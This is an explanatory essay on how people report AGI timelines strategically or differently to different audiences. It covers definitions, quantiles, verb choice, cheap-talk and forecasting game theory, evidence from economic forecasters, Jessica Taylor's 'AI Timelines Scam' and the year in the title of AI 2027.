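# Strategic and Audience-Dependent Reporting of AGI Timelines

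## From a private probability to a public date

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do roughly all the cognitive work humans can. A person's timeline is the set of probabilities they give to AGI, or another named milestone, arriving by particular years. The timing of AGI was once a matter of speculation but is now an active concern for governments, investors and laboratories, according to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a study by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) from the research organisation RAND.

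Many of the people who give timelines in public run AI companies, raise money for research or campaign for regulation, so they have a stake in what their listeners believe. Some may name an early year to create urgency, while others may keep quiet about one for fear of setting off a panic or a race. *Strategic reporting* means choosing what to say about a timeline for its effect on the listener, whether or not the statement is false. *Audience-dependent reporting* means giving different listeners different impressions of the same estimate at about the same time. The two often occur together, but either can occur alone. A campaigner who gives everybody the same exaggerated date is reporting strategically but not audience-dependently. A scientist who shows her colleagues a graph and tells her neighbour a single year gives them different impressions, perhaps without trying to influence anyone.

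Honest reports of an AGI timeline can vary a great deal, starting with what the forecaster means by AGI. One has to know how much they can vary before accusing a forecaster of slanting an estimate.

### What the date is a date for

The term AGI leaves room for very different definitions. OpenAI's charter reserves it for highly autonomous systems that outperform people at "most economically valuable work". Hanna and Bender (2025), in *The Myth of AGI*, quote that line with some scorn because they think such definitions mostly suit the economic arrangements of the people who offer them. Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, require the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult across ten areas of cognition, and on their scale GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 57%. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) sets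 a higher bar. A commercial system must outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour.

Differences of this kind can move a date by decades. For *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues surveyed 2,778 published AI researchers, whose combined answers gave a 50% chance that unaided machines would outperform humans at every task by 2047. The same survey's median date for the "full automation of labor" was 2116. Sarma and colleagues attribute the later date to the second milestone requiring economic deployment as well as capability. Wording may explain some of the gap, since they also report that rephrasing a question about the same definition can shift the answers by 10 to 15 years.

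They distinguish three moments that people tend to conflate when they talk about AGI. First, a capable system exists, probably inside the company that built it. Later it comes into wide use, and later still it measurably changes productivity, employment or the balance of power. A computer scientist who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who expects no major effect on jobs before 2045 may both be right.

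By some definitions, AGI already exists. After OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker NVIDIA, said that AGI had arrived, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said "I do think we're there". The AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out that neither man gave a definition or a test. Musser writes in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* that AGI came several years ago by some older definitions, while by others today's systems still lack essential faculties. People can disagree about whether AGI has arrived even when they look at the same facts. In *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), a single author used the same evidence from 2024 and 2025 to test, under several definitions, the claim that current systems are AGI because they beat a well-educated adult at many cognitive tasks. The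 claim passed under a definition based on performance but failed under definitions based on psychometric testing or on the efficient learning of new skills. It could not be judged under an economic definition because there was too little data on whether AI was replacing labour.

### Which point on the curve

Even after a speaker has settled on a milestone, his forecast, if he has thought about it carefully, is a probability distribution that gives, for each year, the probability that AGI will have arrived by then. This probability rises over time towards a ceiling, which is below 100% if he thinks AGI may never arrive. To report a single date, he can pick a quantile, the year by which the probability reaches a chosen level, such as 50% for the median. He can instead report the mode, the single most likely year, which is earlier than the median when the distribution has a long tail of late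 dates, as these distributions usually do.

The choice of which probability to report as a date matters as much as the definition does. Researchers surveyed by Grace and colleagues in October 2023 gave machines a 10% chance of outperforming humans at every task by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2047, so a newspaper could have accurately reported either year.

*AI 2027*, a widely read scenario of April 2025 about AI overtaking its makers, shows the same thing happening to a single group. Its title names a year, but at publication the median for AGI was 2028 for its lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, and 2031 for his co-author Eli Lifland. In *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), an interview for the podcast AXRP, Lifland said that the team had tried to write down what it thought most likely, but he left open whether that meant the median or the mode. To tell a story at all, the team also had to fill in details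 it thought individually improbable. Lifland put the particular goals of the story's AIs at perhaps 10% or 20%. A reader can easily take the date in the title for a firmer prediction than anyone made.

People drop conditions from forecasts just as easily. The survey's dates apply only "if science continues undisrupted". The median expert on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree, before 2100, that AGI exists. Assuming this happens, the experts' median year was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. The headline "Experts say 2050" is fair only if it includes that assumption. A single forecaster with these numbers would give an overall 40% chance of AGI by 2050 (0.8 × 0.5), and would not reach 50% until some year between 2050 and 2065.

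### Which verb

Speakers and listeners attach different probabilities to words like "could", "expect" and "will". Teigen and Filkuková (2013), in *Can > Will*, showed people how long a set of laptop batteries lasted, from 1.5 to 3.5 hours, and asked them to write natural sentences using "can" or "will". People wrote that a battery *will* last 1.5 or 2.5 hours, but that it *can* last 3.5, the top of the range. Teigen (2022), in *Dimensions of uncertainty communication*, reviews later work in which speakers chose the top value for what is possible even when only 5–10% of the batteries lasted that long. Yet people who hear that something *can* happen tend to think it probable. Many speakers also use "will" for outcomes they think are merely likely.

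These experiments concerned batteries and similar goods, and the verb does not always matter much. In *Textual health warning labels on snus (Swedish moist snuff)*, readers of a warning with "will" rated the ten-year health risk somewhat higher than readers of warnings with "can", but their ratings of the one-year risk did not reliably differ. The word "expect" suggests a probability above one half, as Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* notes about Anthropic's forecast.

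Phrases that convey the same probability can also make a listener focus on either the chance that an event will happen or the chance that it won't. Teigen describes a study in which people advised a migraine patient about a new treatment. Nearly all recommended it when told there was "some possibility" it would help, but only a third did when told it was "quite uncertain" it would help. People take both phrases to mean a chance of about 30–35%.

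### Three true sentences

Now take an invented forecaster, speaking at the end of 2026. She gives AGI, on a definition she has stated, a 10% chance by the end of 2028, 50% by the end of 2033 and 90% by the end of 2055. She can truthfully say any of the following:

- "It could come within two years."
- "I expect it in the early 2030s."
- "It may take decades."

The first sentence reports her 10% quantile, using the verb people usually choose for an outcome of about that probability, but her listeners will probably think she means something more likely. The second reports her median and is the best short answer of the three, though it can also mislead. She gives only a 40% chance that AGI arrives in the five years from 2029 through 2033, so anyone who takes her to mean that it will more likely than not arrive in those years overestimates her confidence. The third relies on the late end of her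 distribution. She gives a 10% chance that AGI comes after 2055 or never, so the chance that it is at least twenty years off must be at least 10%.

An investor who hears only her first sentence and a legislator who hears only her third will form incompatible expectations about the future, and each could cite a recording of her as evidence.

Whether she deceived her listeners depends on facts the recordings leave out. She would be *lying* if she said "I expect it by 2028" or told the legislator that AGI was almost certainly more than twenty years away, because she believes neither. She would be *misleading by selection* if she chose a true statement because it would leave this listener with a belief that she knows is wrong but finds useful. In *honest simplification* she also leaves out most of the curve, but she does so for the listener's sake or for lack of time, and she tries to give him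 a roughly correct view. She can still convey the spread. AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* recommends that anyone who wants one simple line from such a survey give a range of years instead of the median alone. It is an *honest change of mind* if the curve itself has moved and she says so.

Selection and simplification can produce the same statement, but they differ in the speaker's reasons. Nobody else can inspect those reasons, but one sign of simplification is that the speaker has nothing to fear if the listener later sees the whole curve.

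Changes of mind are easier to trace. *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, from the AI Futures Project, the group behind the AI 2027 scenario, gives a dated record of them. Kokotajlo's median stood at 2027 from late 2022 until January 2025, moved to 2028 the next month because a colleague's argument about benchmarks had convinced him, and had reached December 2030 by January 2026. Lifland's moved from 2060 in 2021 to 2031 in April 2025, then back out to 2035. A record like this lets readers check whether a new date came with a reason and whether everyone heard it, though it cannot prove that either man believed his numbers.

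### How to tell tailoring from the rest

Evidence of tailoring requires comparing statements that the same speaker made to different audiences, about the same milestone and in the same period. If the forecast years differ, one must still rule out that the speaker used a different definition, gave a different quantile or had really changed their forecast between statements.

Comparisons that skip these steps can mislead. Around the turn of 2026, several newspapers, including the *Guardian* and the *Independent*, reported that Kokotajlo had pushed back his date. According to the AI Futures Project, they compared an old mode with a new figure based on medians, and mistook a forecast that used Lifland's settings for Kokotajlo's own. The project concedes that it had not displayed its old medians prominently. Kokotajlo's median had in fact moved two to three years later, so the newspapers were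 right about the direction of the change.

"The same period" has to be short, because forecasts can change within months. In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo's median for an "automated coder" (an AI that a company would rather keep than all its human software engineers) moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 in about three months. If he had told one audience the first date in January and another the second in April, he would have looked two-faced even though he was sincere both times.

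The quantile needs more care because choosing which one to report is the most common form of selection. If a speaker gives investors her 10% year and legislators her 90% year, the two statements are consistent, so she has not lied. She is still reporting selectively if she repeatedly gives the early year to one kind of listener and the late year to the other, but a single pair of quotations cannot establish that pattern.

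It also cannot show who raised the subject. Teigen reports that people choose negative phrases such as "not certain" when the other person has overstated the chances, and positive ones when the other person has understated them. A forecaster who tells excited investors that AGI is far from certain, and a sceptical committee that it is quite possible, may be trying to move both towards the same probability. So a comparison of a speaker's answers needs to include the questions that prompted them.

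The test can't detect a speaker who gives every audience the same strategically adjusted date, because his answers will be consistent. Detecting the adjustment requires some evidence of what he privately believes.

### What the listeners can do

A speaker's reasons for shading an estimate depend on the audience. Investors decide whether to provide money. Belsunces Gonçalves (2025) argues in *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* that promises set in a vague future keep attracting investment and attention because nobody can yet check them. The paper is a theoretical reading of industry statements and does not measure how much money any given date brings in. Lawmakers can fund the speaker's work, regulate it or leave it alone, and the date affects which they choose. Sarma and colleagues report that in war games held in 2024, participants' policy recommendations varied dramatically with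 how they defined AGI and how much time they thought they had. Recruits choose where to work, and a near date makes the job look urgent. Colleagues are the most likely to notice a bad argument and can damage the speaker's reputation for it. The public votes, buys the products and may remember a date that passed without incident.

Different audiences often hear the same statement. In January 2025, the investor Masayoshi Son said that AGI was "coming very, very soon" at President Trump's press conference on Stargate, an AI infrastructure project, where financiers, officials and voters could all hear him. A speaker can't tailor a remark like that to one audience. It is useful to compare it with what the same speaker tells a prospective shareholder or a regulator about the same milestone in the same weeks.

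## What game theory predicts when the speaker has a stake

Investors and legislators know that the head of an AI company wants something from them, so they can discount what he says about AGI. He can expect this and exaggerate to compensate. Economists have modelled such exchanges since the early 1980s. Their models predict fairly precisely how much a listener can learn from a speaker whose motive he knows, and researchers have tested some of these predictions on professional forecasters of economic growth.

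### One speaker and one listener

*Cheap talk* is a message that costs nothing to send and that the listener cannot check when he receives it, such as a forecaster's report of her private probability of AGI by 2030. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) gives the standard model. A speaker observes the *state*, a fact the listener doesn't know, and sends him a *message*. He then takes an *action* that affects them both. Her *bias* is the gap between the action she wants him to take and the action that is best for him.

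Suppose the state is how urgent it is to prepare for AGI, from 0 (no hurry) to 1 (an emergency), and the listener initially considers every value equally likely. He wants his response to match the true urgency. The speaker wants it to be higher by 0.05, which is her bias, *b*. Each person's loss is the square of the distance between the listener's response and the one that person wanted, and both know all of this.

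The speaker can't remain both precise and honest here. If the listener took her at her word, a speaker who privately put the urgency at 0.40 would say 0.45. Once he had learned to subtract 0.05, she would say 0.50, and so on. Crawford and Sobel showed that in equilibrium, where neither side can gain by changing strategy alone, the speaker in effect reports only which of several intervals the urgency lies in. (Their proof that such equilibria exist contained mistakes, which Kono and Kandori (2021) repaired in *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982) "Strategic Information Transmission"* without changing the theorem.) Coarse messages keep her honest because she can't exaggerate by just a little, and the next message up would produce a far stronger response than she wants.

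The listener's best response to each message is the midpoint of its interval. A speaker on the boundary between two intervals must be indifferent between the two midpoints, so her preferred response, the boundary plus *b*, must lie halfway between them. This makes each interval longer than the one below it by 4*b*, or 0.2 in this example. With N intervals, the extra lengths add up to 2N(N−1)*b*, which must be less than 1, the length of the whole scale. Three intervals give 0.6 and four give 1.2, so she can use at most three.

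| What she says, in effect | Urgency she privately sees | His response |
|---|---|---|
| "Not urgent" | 0 to 0.13 | 0.07 |
| "Fairly urgent" | 0.13 to 0.47 | 0.30 |
| "Very urgent" | 0.47 to 1 | 0.73 |

The speaker at 0.40 would like a response of 0.45. She says "fairly urgent", because 0.30 is closer to that than 0.73 is.

The most urgent message is also the least precise, since it covers more than half the scale. If a message were reserved for an urgency of 0.95, a speaker who puts the urgency at 0.90 would also send it, because she wants exactly the response it would produce. In this equilibrium, the speaker at 0.95 sends the same message as one at 0.50 and gets the same response. This is a serious problem for anyone who has truly alarming news and is known to want to alarm people.

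Her bias doesn't help her. The listener discounts correctly, so his average response is 0.5, the same as if she always told the exact truth. Her expected loss is about 0.018, compared with 0.0025 if she could commit to honesty. With a bias of 1/4 or more, she cannot credibly distinguish even two intervals, so her words carry no information. A "babbling" equilibrium also exists at any bias, in which he ignores her and she has no reason to say anything meaningful.

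Only some of what a company says about AGI is cheap talk. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* contrasts cheap talk with an approach that treats information as verifiable, so that a speaker may withhold it but cannot lie. A company's spending on chips comes close to being verifiable, because an auditor could check the figure, but could not check the chief executive's median year for AGI.

### A second audience

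An AI company may want investors to think AGI is near and regulators to think it is far off. *Cheap Talk with Two Audiences* (Farrell and Gibbons, 1989) models how a speaker's honesty towards one audience changes when another is listening. The speaker knows which of two states is true, and each audience chooses between two actions.

A hypothetical company knows whether AGI is near or far. The table shows what it gains or loses when an audience believes "near" instead of "far".

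| The truth | Investors believe "near" | Regulators believe "near" | Both believe "near" |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGI is near | +3 | −2 | +1 |
| AGI is far | +1 | −2 | −1 |

In private, the company always tells investors that AGI is "near" and regulators that it is "far", so neither audience learns anything. A public statement reaches both. If AGI is near, the company gains 1 by saying so. If AGI is far, it would lose 1 by saying "near", so it says "far". Both audiences can therefore believe the public statement, though neither could believe a private one. Farrell and Gibbons call this *mutual discipline*. Their example is a firm that wants a high bond rating and low wage demands from its union.

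The result depends heavily on the first column. The company gains more from optimistic investors when AGI is near, perhaps because it can use their money before they lose patience. If it gained 3 either way, it would say "near" in public regardless of the truth. If it stood to lose 4 from regulators, it would always say "far". So a public statement deserves more trust than a private one only when the speaker has roughly equal incentives to lie in both directions.

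A speaker who would be honest with one audience can also have reason to lie when a second is listening. Suppose the company gains 1 whenever regulators believe the truth, and if it is far from AGI, it gains 2 when investors think it is near. It would tell regulators the truth in private, but in public it would claim to be near even when it was far, because the 2 it gains from investors outweighs the 1 it loses with regulators. Farrell and Gibbons call this *subversion* and suggest it is why letters of recommendation may be less honest when their subjects will read them.

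They also proved that a speaker with reason to be honest with each audience in private has reason to be honest in public. This result depends on there being only two states. McLean (2008), in *A Cheap Talk Game with Multiple Audiences*, allowed the speaker three possible types and found cases where the speaker can credibly convey information in private but not in public. Real companies' timelines are not limited to "near" and "far", so the argument for making companies speak in public is weaker than the two-state model suggests.

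A company may do even better by staying silent in public. Farrell and Gibbons describe a boss with one promotion to offer and two candidates, each of whom will stay as long as she has a fair chance of getting it, so he keeps both by saying nothing. Suppose that when a company is silent, investors assume AGI is near and regulators assume it is far. With the payoffs in the table, a silent company gets 3 when AGI is near and 1 when it is far, while an honest public statement would get it 1 and 0, so it prefers not to speak publicly. Farrell and Gibbons expect a speaker in this position to refuse to make public statements but still be willing to make private ones, which will be meaningless.

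In *Cheap Talk with Multiple Audiences*, Battaglini and Makarov had subjects play games of this type in the laboratory. Adding a second audience changed what senders communicated to the first, and senders conveyed more information when the theory allowed for honest communication than when it predicted only babbling.

### Wanting to look like a good forecaster

Some forecasters don't care what their listeners do with a forecast and only want to seem good at the job. Ottaviani and Sørensen (2006) show in *The strategy of professional forecasting* that even these forecasters can still be dishonest.

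Suppose public information points to AGI in 2040, while a forecaster's own evidence points to 2030. If the two are equally reliable, her honest forecast is 2035. Listeners who think she is honest can work backwards from 2035 and infer that her private evidence pointed to 2030. When AGI arrives, they will judge her by how close that evidence was. But she expects AGI in 2035, so she expects her evidence to look five years too early. She would seem better informed if they thought it had pointed to 2035, so she announces a date halfway between 2035 and 2040. In general, if an honest forecast gives private evidence a weight of *w*, her best deviation from honesty gives it *w*². Here the weight falls from a half to a quarter, and her forecast is closer to the consensus than her belief is.

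If a forecaster distorted her reports to look skilled, sensible listeners would see through it. As with the biased speaker, she could then no longer communicate precisely, and only coarse messages would be credible. Marinovic, Ottaviani and Sørensen (2011), in *Forecasters' Objectives and Strategies*, explain that she can credibly tell people the direction in which her evidence departs from the consensus, but not how far. Her wish to look like a good forecaster therefore makes her forecasts less informative.

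Two changes to the set-up push forecasts away from the consensus instead. The first is that she knows how talented she is. She then has a reason to exaggerate, because better-informed people's forecasts stray further from the consensus, so a bold forecast suggests talent. The second is a contest in which the closest forecast wins the prize and ties share it. Moving a little further from the consensus than her honest forecast hardly reduces her chance of being right, and if she is right, she shares the prize with fewer rivals. With very many contestants, the equilibrium weight on private evidence is (√(τ² + 4ντ) − τ)/2ν, where τ is the precision of the private evidence and ν that of the public information. When the two are equal, the weight is about 0.62, and she announces 2034.

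So the same beliefs can produce a forecast of 2034, 2035 or some time in 2037, depending on how people reward the forecaster. Marinovic and colleagues combined the two incentives in one model and found that the forecast is honest only if the incentives happen to cancel out exactly.

### What economic forecasters do

Economic growth forecasts are a good place to look for these effects because many people predict the same number each year and later learn the actual figure. In *Rational Bias in Macroeconomic Forecasts*, Laster, Bennett and Geoum (1999) modeled forecasters who all hold identical beliefs and whose employers pay them partly for accuracy and partly for the publicity of being the one who got it right. These forecasters still make different predictions, and those whose pay depends most on publicity deviate furthest from the consensus.

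To test this, Laster and colleagues used the 1,197 forecasts of next year's US growth that 129 firms gave in the December issues of the newsletter *Blue Chip Economic Indicators* from 1976 to 1995. Manufacturers and other industrial corporations, which use forecasts mainly for their own planning, differed from the consensus by 0.37 percentage points on average. Independent forecasters, whose business depends on being noticed, differed by 0.82 points. Over the whole period, the consensus was more accurate than all but one of the 38 firms with long enough records to compare.

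The independents also made the largest errors, so the pattern may only show that they were worse at forecasting. There is a little evidence about people whose incentives changed, which is more telling. Lamont (2002), in *Macroeconomics Forecasts and Microeconomic Forecasters*, used *Business Week*'s year-end forecasts from 1971 to 1992, which covered 118 economists and 15 computer models. He found that forecasters became more radical and less accurate as they grew older and more established. According to The University of Chicago Magazine's *The Numbers Game* (1996), ten more years of experience went with growth forecasts 0.22 points further from the consensus. The effect came mostly from 11 people who founded firms bearing their own names, while economists who stayed with one employer hardly changed. That supports the publicity theory, but 11 people is a small sample.

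Later tests have supported the finding about employers more than the one about age. Mitchell and Pearce (2004), in *Professional Forecasts of Interest Rates and Exchange Rates*, studied economists whose names and forecasts the *Wall Street Journal* printed between 1982 and 2002. Independent economists again made more extreme predictions than those at banks and securities firms, but economists did not become more extreme with age. Mitchell and Pearce report that Pons-Novell (2003) found the same in unemployment forecasts.

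In *Macroeconomic Forecasts and Microeconomic Forecasters in the Survey of Professional Forecasters* (1997), Stark also did not find Lamont's result in the Philadelphia Federal Reserve's Survey of Professional Forecasters, which withholds forecasters' names. Marinovic and colleagues found that forecasts in this anonymous survey were even more spread out than those in *Business Week*, although forecasters who exaggerate for publicity would be expected to stop when nobody can identify them. People in the industry told the researchers that forecasters often submit the numbers they have already prepared for publication, so anonymity may not reveal what they privately think.

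Marinovic and colleagues also used 1,318 *Business Week* forecasts made between 1972 and 2004 to estimate how much weight forecasters put on their own information. The estimate was 0.27, about twice the 0.13 that honest forecasters would have used under the study's assumptions. The researchers concede that overconfidence would produce the same figure.

None of this shows economists slanting forecasts in the direction that suits their employers. Laster and colleagues looked for such a slant but found that a forecaster's industry explained less than 1% of the variation in whether forecasts were above or below the consensus. That may be because few of these employers gain much from a rosy forecast of national growth. The evidence is different for stock analysts, whose firms often do business with the companies they cover. Chen and Jiang found in *Analysts’ Weighting of Private and Public Information*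 that analysts give their private information too much weight, especially when it is more favourable than the consensus. Marinovic and colleagues cite research in which optimistic analysts had more successful careers than equally accurate colleagues. The incentives of an AI company's chief executive are probably closer to a stock analyst's than to those of an economist at a manufacturer.

### Where AGI forecasts fit the models badly

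Forecasts of US economic growth can be checked against the figure the government publishes every January, but people still disagree about whether AGI has already arrived. A forecaster who named 2026 can therefore claim to have been right under one definition while a rival who named 2040 waits for a different definition to be met. Vague milestones also weaken the pressure that speaking in public puts on a company to tell every audience the same thing. If investors take "AGI" to mean a very profitable product and regulators take it to mean a machine that can replace every worker, a company can publicly announce that "AGI is near" and still tell the two groups different things.

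Feedback on AGI forecasts is also slow. A firm that stayed in the *Blue Chip* survey for twenty years got twenty results, while someone who forecasts AGI for 2045 will get one, possibly after they have retired. Marinovic and colleagues show that if the outcome never became known, forecasters who cared only about their reputations would repeat the consensus. That result assumes they don't know their own ability. If they do, they still have an incentive to make bold forecasts to seem talented. Laster and colleagues also mention a "Rolodex hypothesis", that journalists keep calling people with extreme views whether or not they turn out to be right. This seems to fit AGI better than a contest does, because it doesn't require a winner. It also implies that a forecaster will consistently predict early dates or consistently predict late ones, much as perennial bulls and bears do with markets in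 finance.

Ottaviani and Sørensen assume, in their main model, that a forecast cannot affect what it predicts. But a forecast that AGI will arrive early may attract money and talent that bring it closer. In Crawford and Sobel's model, the listener knows the exact size and direction of the speaker's bias. Someone listening to an AI executive may know neither, since the executive could want to create more urgency to raise money or less to avoid regulation. A listener who misjudges the bias may believe an exaggeration or discount an honest warning.

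These models fit real speakers worst in assuming that a speaker knows what she believes and then decides what to report. Real speakers may partly believe their own pitch. Laster and colleagues describe a finding by the economist Takatoshi Ito that exchange-rate forecasts leaned towards whatever would benefit the forecaster's employer. Ito called this "wishful expectations" and could not say whether it was deliberate. Speakers can also be overconfident without any motive. Axios' *Forecasters get more overconfident the further into the future they look* (2024) describes a test in which forecasters were too cautious about periods of less than a year but significantly overconfident about periods of one to two years. Most AGI forecasts extend much further ahead.

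A slanted forecast can be reasonable from the forecaster's point of view. Elliott, Komunjer and Timmermann (2005), in *Biases in Macroeconomic Forecasts*, showed that the usual statistical tests can hardly distinguish an irrational forecaster from one who considers errors in one direction worse than errors in the other. Someone who dreads being caught unprepared by AGI may therefore settle on an early date and give it to everyone who asks.

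A founder who has spent years telling investors that AGI will come by 2028 may have come to believe it. He would then bet on it and tell a regulator or a friend the same thing, but his investors would still be right to discount his forecast.

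## Naming an early date to create urgency, or withholding one to prevent harm

Unlike a founder who wants investment, a campaigner who names an early date or a researcher who withholds one may be trying only to prevent harm. But both are guessing how listeners will react, and psychologists and sociologists have tested similar guesses in other fields.

### From the date to the vote

Suppose a campaigner tells a legislator in 2026 that AGI could arrive by 2028. For this to have the effect he wants, she has to believe it, or at least think 2028 more likely than she did before. She also has to feel that it concerns her, perhaps because 2028 falls within her term, and put it ahead of other business. Then she has to choose the measure he has in mind, such as a limit on training large models, rather than conclude that her country should build AGI first. If she does nothing, he has only wasted his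 effort, but if she chooses the wrong measure, he may have made things worse.

Experiments suggest that a near deadline can prompt people to act. In *Choice under Conflict*, Tversky and Shafir (1992) offered students $5 to fill in and return a long questionnaire. Of those given five days, 60% returned it, compared with 42% of those given three weeks and 25% of those given no deadline. But a deadline can also lead people to do the wrong thing first. In *The Mere Urgency Effect*, Zhu, Yang and Hsee (2018) found that people often chose the less rewarding of two tasks because it seemed about to expire, even when they had plenty of time for either.

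The students knew exactly when the offer would lapse and what they had to do to get the money, but the legislator who hears a forecast of 2028 doesn't know whether that year is right or which law would help.

Research on *psychological distance*, meaning how remote an event feels in time, place or likelihood, is closer to the situation of a campaigner who names an early AGI date. Much of it concerns climate change. *The Psychological Distance of Climate Change* (Spence, Poortinga and Pidgeon, 2012) reports a survey of 1,822 British adults in which those who felt climate change was closer were generally more concerned. But people who expected serious harm in distant developing countries were also more willing to act, and a survey can't show whether closeness causes concern or the other way round. *Psychological responses to the proximity of climate change* (Brügger and colleagues, 2015) reviews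 attempts to motivate people by stressing nearby consequences and reports that these had not had the expected effect. It is plausible that naming an early date would motivate people, but a similar approach has done rather poorly with climate change, the nearest comparable case.

A speaker can also dwell on early dates without meaning to frighten anyone. Owen Cotton-Barratt argued in *Allocating Risk Mitigation Across Time* that if a danger comes early, fewer people will have worked on it by then, so an hour of work aimed at that case accomplishes more. Someone who gives AGI a 10% chance within three years might therefore sensibly spend half her time preparing for that case. If she also spends half her time on it when she talks about AGI, her listeners will probably think she considers it much more likely than 10%, though she has said nothing false.

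### "The AI Timelines Scam"

Jessica Taylor, a former researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that studies the dangers of advanced AI, argued in 2019 that money and status were making AGI forecasts too early. Her essay, *The AI Timelines Scam*, has roughly this structure:

- Premise 1: Near predictions attract funding.
- Premise 2: Fear that a rival will get there first attracts more.
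- Premise 3: The AI field treats its critics in ways that protect the early dates.
- Conclusion: Estimates of when AGI will arrive lean systematically early, and people "are being duped into believing a lie".

She cites the Human Brain Project in support of the first premise. Its founder, Henry Markram, predicted in 2009 that it would simulate a human brain by 2019, and by her figures the European Union gave it €1.3 billion. She argues that anyone asking for a very large sum has to claim that the result will be worth it, and that an AI project is worth more if AGI is close.

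Taylor's example for the second is the Fifth Generation Computer Systems project, which the Japanese government began in 1982 to produce artificial intelligence with machines that would carry out huge numbers of logical inferences in parallel. It cost about $400 million over ten years, and most observers consider it a failure. It also alarmed Japan's competitors. The Pentagon's research agency began its own Strategic Computing Initiative in 1983 and spent about a billion dollars on it over the next decade. Taylor heard something similar in her own conversations. People feared that DeepMind or China would soon build AGI, so they thought "we" had to build it first and discuss strategy only in private.

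The Fifth Generation story supports Taylor's premise that fear of a rival brings in money. It is weaker evidence of a scam, because the Japanese engineers seem to have tried to build what they promised, and the Americans who worried about them may simply have been wrong. A reader raised the same objection to her other example, the supposed "missile gap" between the United States and the Soviet Union. Taylor had called the gap a lie by the US Air Force, but the source she linked described faulty intelligence that politicians then exploited.

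The third premise rests on how two critics were treated. Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher, argued in 1965 that the AI methods of the day were not enough, and according to Taylor other researchers shunned him for it. Gary Marcus, a psychologist and longtime critic of deep learning, got a mostly hostile response when he repeated his criticisms on Twitter in 2018. Some researchers told him to propose an alternative or keep quiet, and one told him to take his complaints to the field before the press. Taylor points out that if critics must offer their own plans for AGI, every acceptable criticism will include another account of how AGI might come soon.

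Most of the people who attacked Marcus did not think AGI was near, which weakens this ingenious argument. Yann LeCun, one of the most prominent critics, repeatedly told the public that truly intelligent machines were very far off. Another critic, Zachary Lipton, told Taylor that she had quoted him slightly out of context and that he was more sceptical of near-term AGI than Marcus was. She added a note to the essay.

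Other readers objected that social pressure also favours late dates. In 2019 a late date was the respectable view in AI research. People who remembered the "AI winters", when funding collapsed after earlier booms, had good reason not to sound as if they were overselling the field. A professor who said that AGI was remote but that narrower applications would transform industry could get most of the funding and avoid the awkward questions. Some critics added that equally persuasive anecdotes could be collected for a bias in either direction, so Taylor's should not change anyone's view much. She replied that she could not have written an equally strong essay about the opposite bias without lying. One critic proposed surveying AI researchers on what they would feel uncomfortable saying, which would have been better evidence than either side had.

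A little direct testimony from inside AI forecasting supports Taylor. In the AI Futures Project's record of its members' views, Lifland writes that in 2021 he discounted early dates because he thought people interested in AI safety were biased towards them, or selected for them. By mid-2024 his median had moved from 2038 to 2035, partly, he thinks, because he was spending a lot of time around people with shorter timelines. He may have been conforming or persuaded by good arguments.

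The word "scam" caused a separate dispute. A critic wanted to reserve words like "lie" for conscious deceit and call the rest honest reports of biased reasoning. Taylor answered that Bernie Madoff's pyramid scheme worked the same way no matter how much of it he admitted to himself. An investor deciding how much to trust a predicted date can agree with her, because he loses the same money whether or not the deceit is conscious. But calling something a scam also accuses particular people, and their state of mind matters to whether the accusation is fair.

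Taylor closed with a survey in which 73% of technology executives said that AGI would arrive within ten years, which she took as a sign of how far the deception had spread. The executives' forecast has held up much better than she expected. One reader who returned to the essay six years later admitted to having been far too pessimistic about AI's practical impact, and wrote that the boosters had been right about the direction in 2019, whatever their incentives. Taylor had deliberately set the technical arguments aside to study the people making them, an approach that can show that a chief executive's word is weak evidence for a forecast but can't show that the forecast is wrong.

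### The year in the title of *AI 2027*

In *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) wrote that they aimed for "predictive accuracy" and that the scenario was not an exhortation, though they also hoped it would start a broad conversation about how to steer towards good futures. Lifland told AXRP that the team had not found any good scenarios that followed events all the way through.

As far as the public record shows, none of the five authors had a median forecast of 2027 when *AI 2027* appeared. Kokotajlo's median was 2028 and Lifland's was 2031. In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, Scott Alexander, who had rewritten the scenario in a livelier style, put his own median and those of other team members in the later 2020s or early 2030s. He suggested reading it as an "80th percentile fast scenario". A co-author put the scenario at about his 20th percentile, with a median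 in the early 2030s.

Kokotajlo's median estimate was 2027 while the team drafted the scenario in 2024, and he revised it only during editing. Alexander said the team kept 2027 because it was still Kokotajlo's single most likely year "and because it would be annoying to change". According to a co-author, the team had always meant the scenario to represent Kokotajlo's view, so they did not average it with anyone else's.

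A few months after publication, a critic asked whether the authors had really believed in the date or had wanted a date close enough to scare people. Kokotajlo replied, "Yes, I honestly thought the timeline was that short." He added that a footnote on the front page had given longer medians from the start, and that he had mentioned his own in interviews.

His earlier statements support him, since he had settled on 2027 more than a year before he had a scenario to promote. According to the AI Futures Project, he wrote in February 2024 that he expected to need some money within three years because the chance of AGI would reach 50% around then. He also published later and later dates during 2025, while the scenario was drawing attention, which someone who only wanted to alarm people had little reason to do.

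Kokotajlo recalled that discussions within the team had convinced him that the title should be short and contain "27", though for a while he had argued for *What Superintelligence Looks Like*. A co-author said he had given some weight to the importance of telling people that things could get crazy very soon, but wasn't sure this had affected the choice of year. He also said that catchiness had not been an explicit consideration. It seems that Kokotajlo sincerely believed in the date and that the team put it in the title at least partly for its effect on readers. That makes the title a mild case of strategic reporting, with the correction in a footnote.

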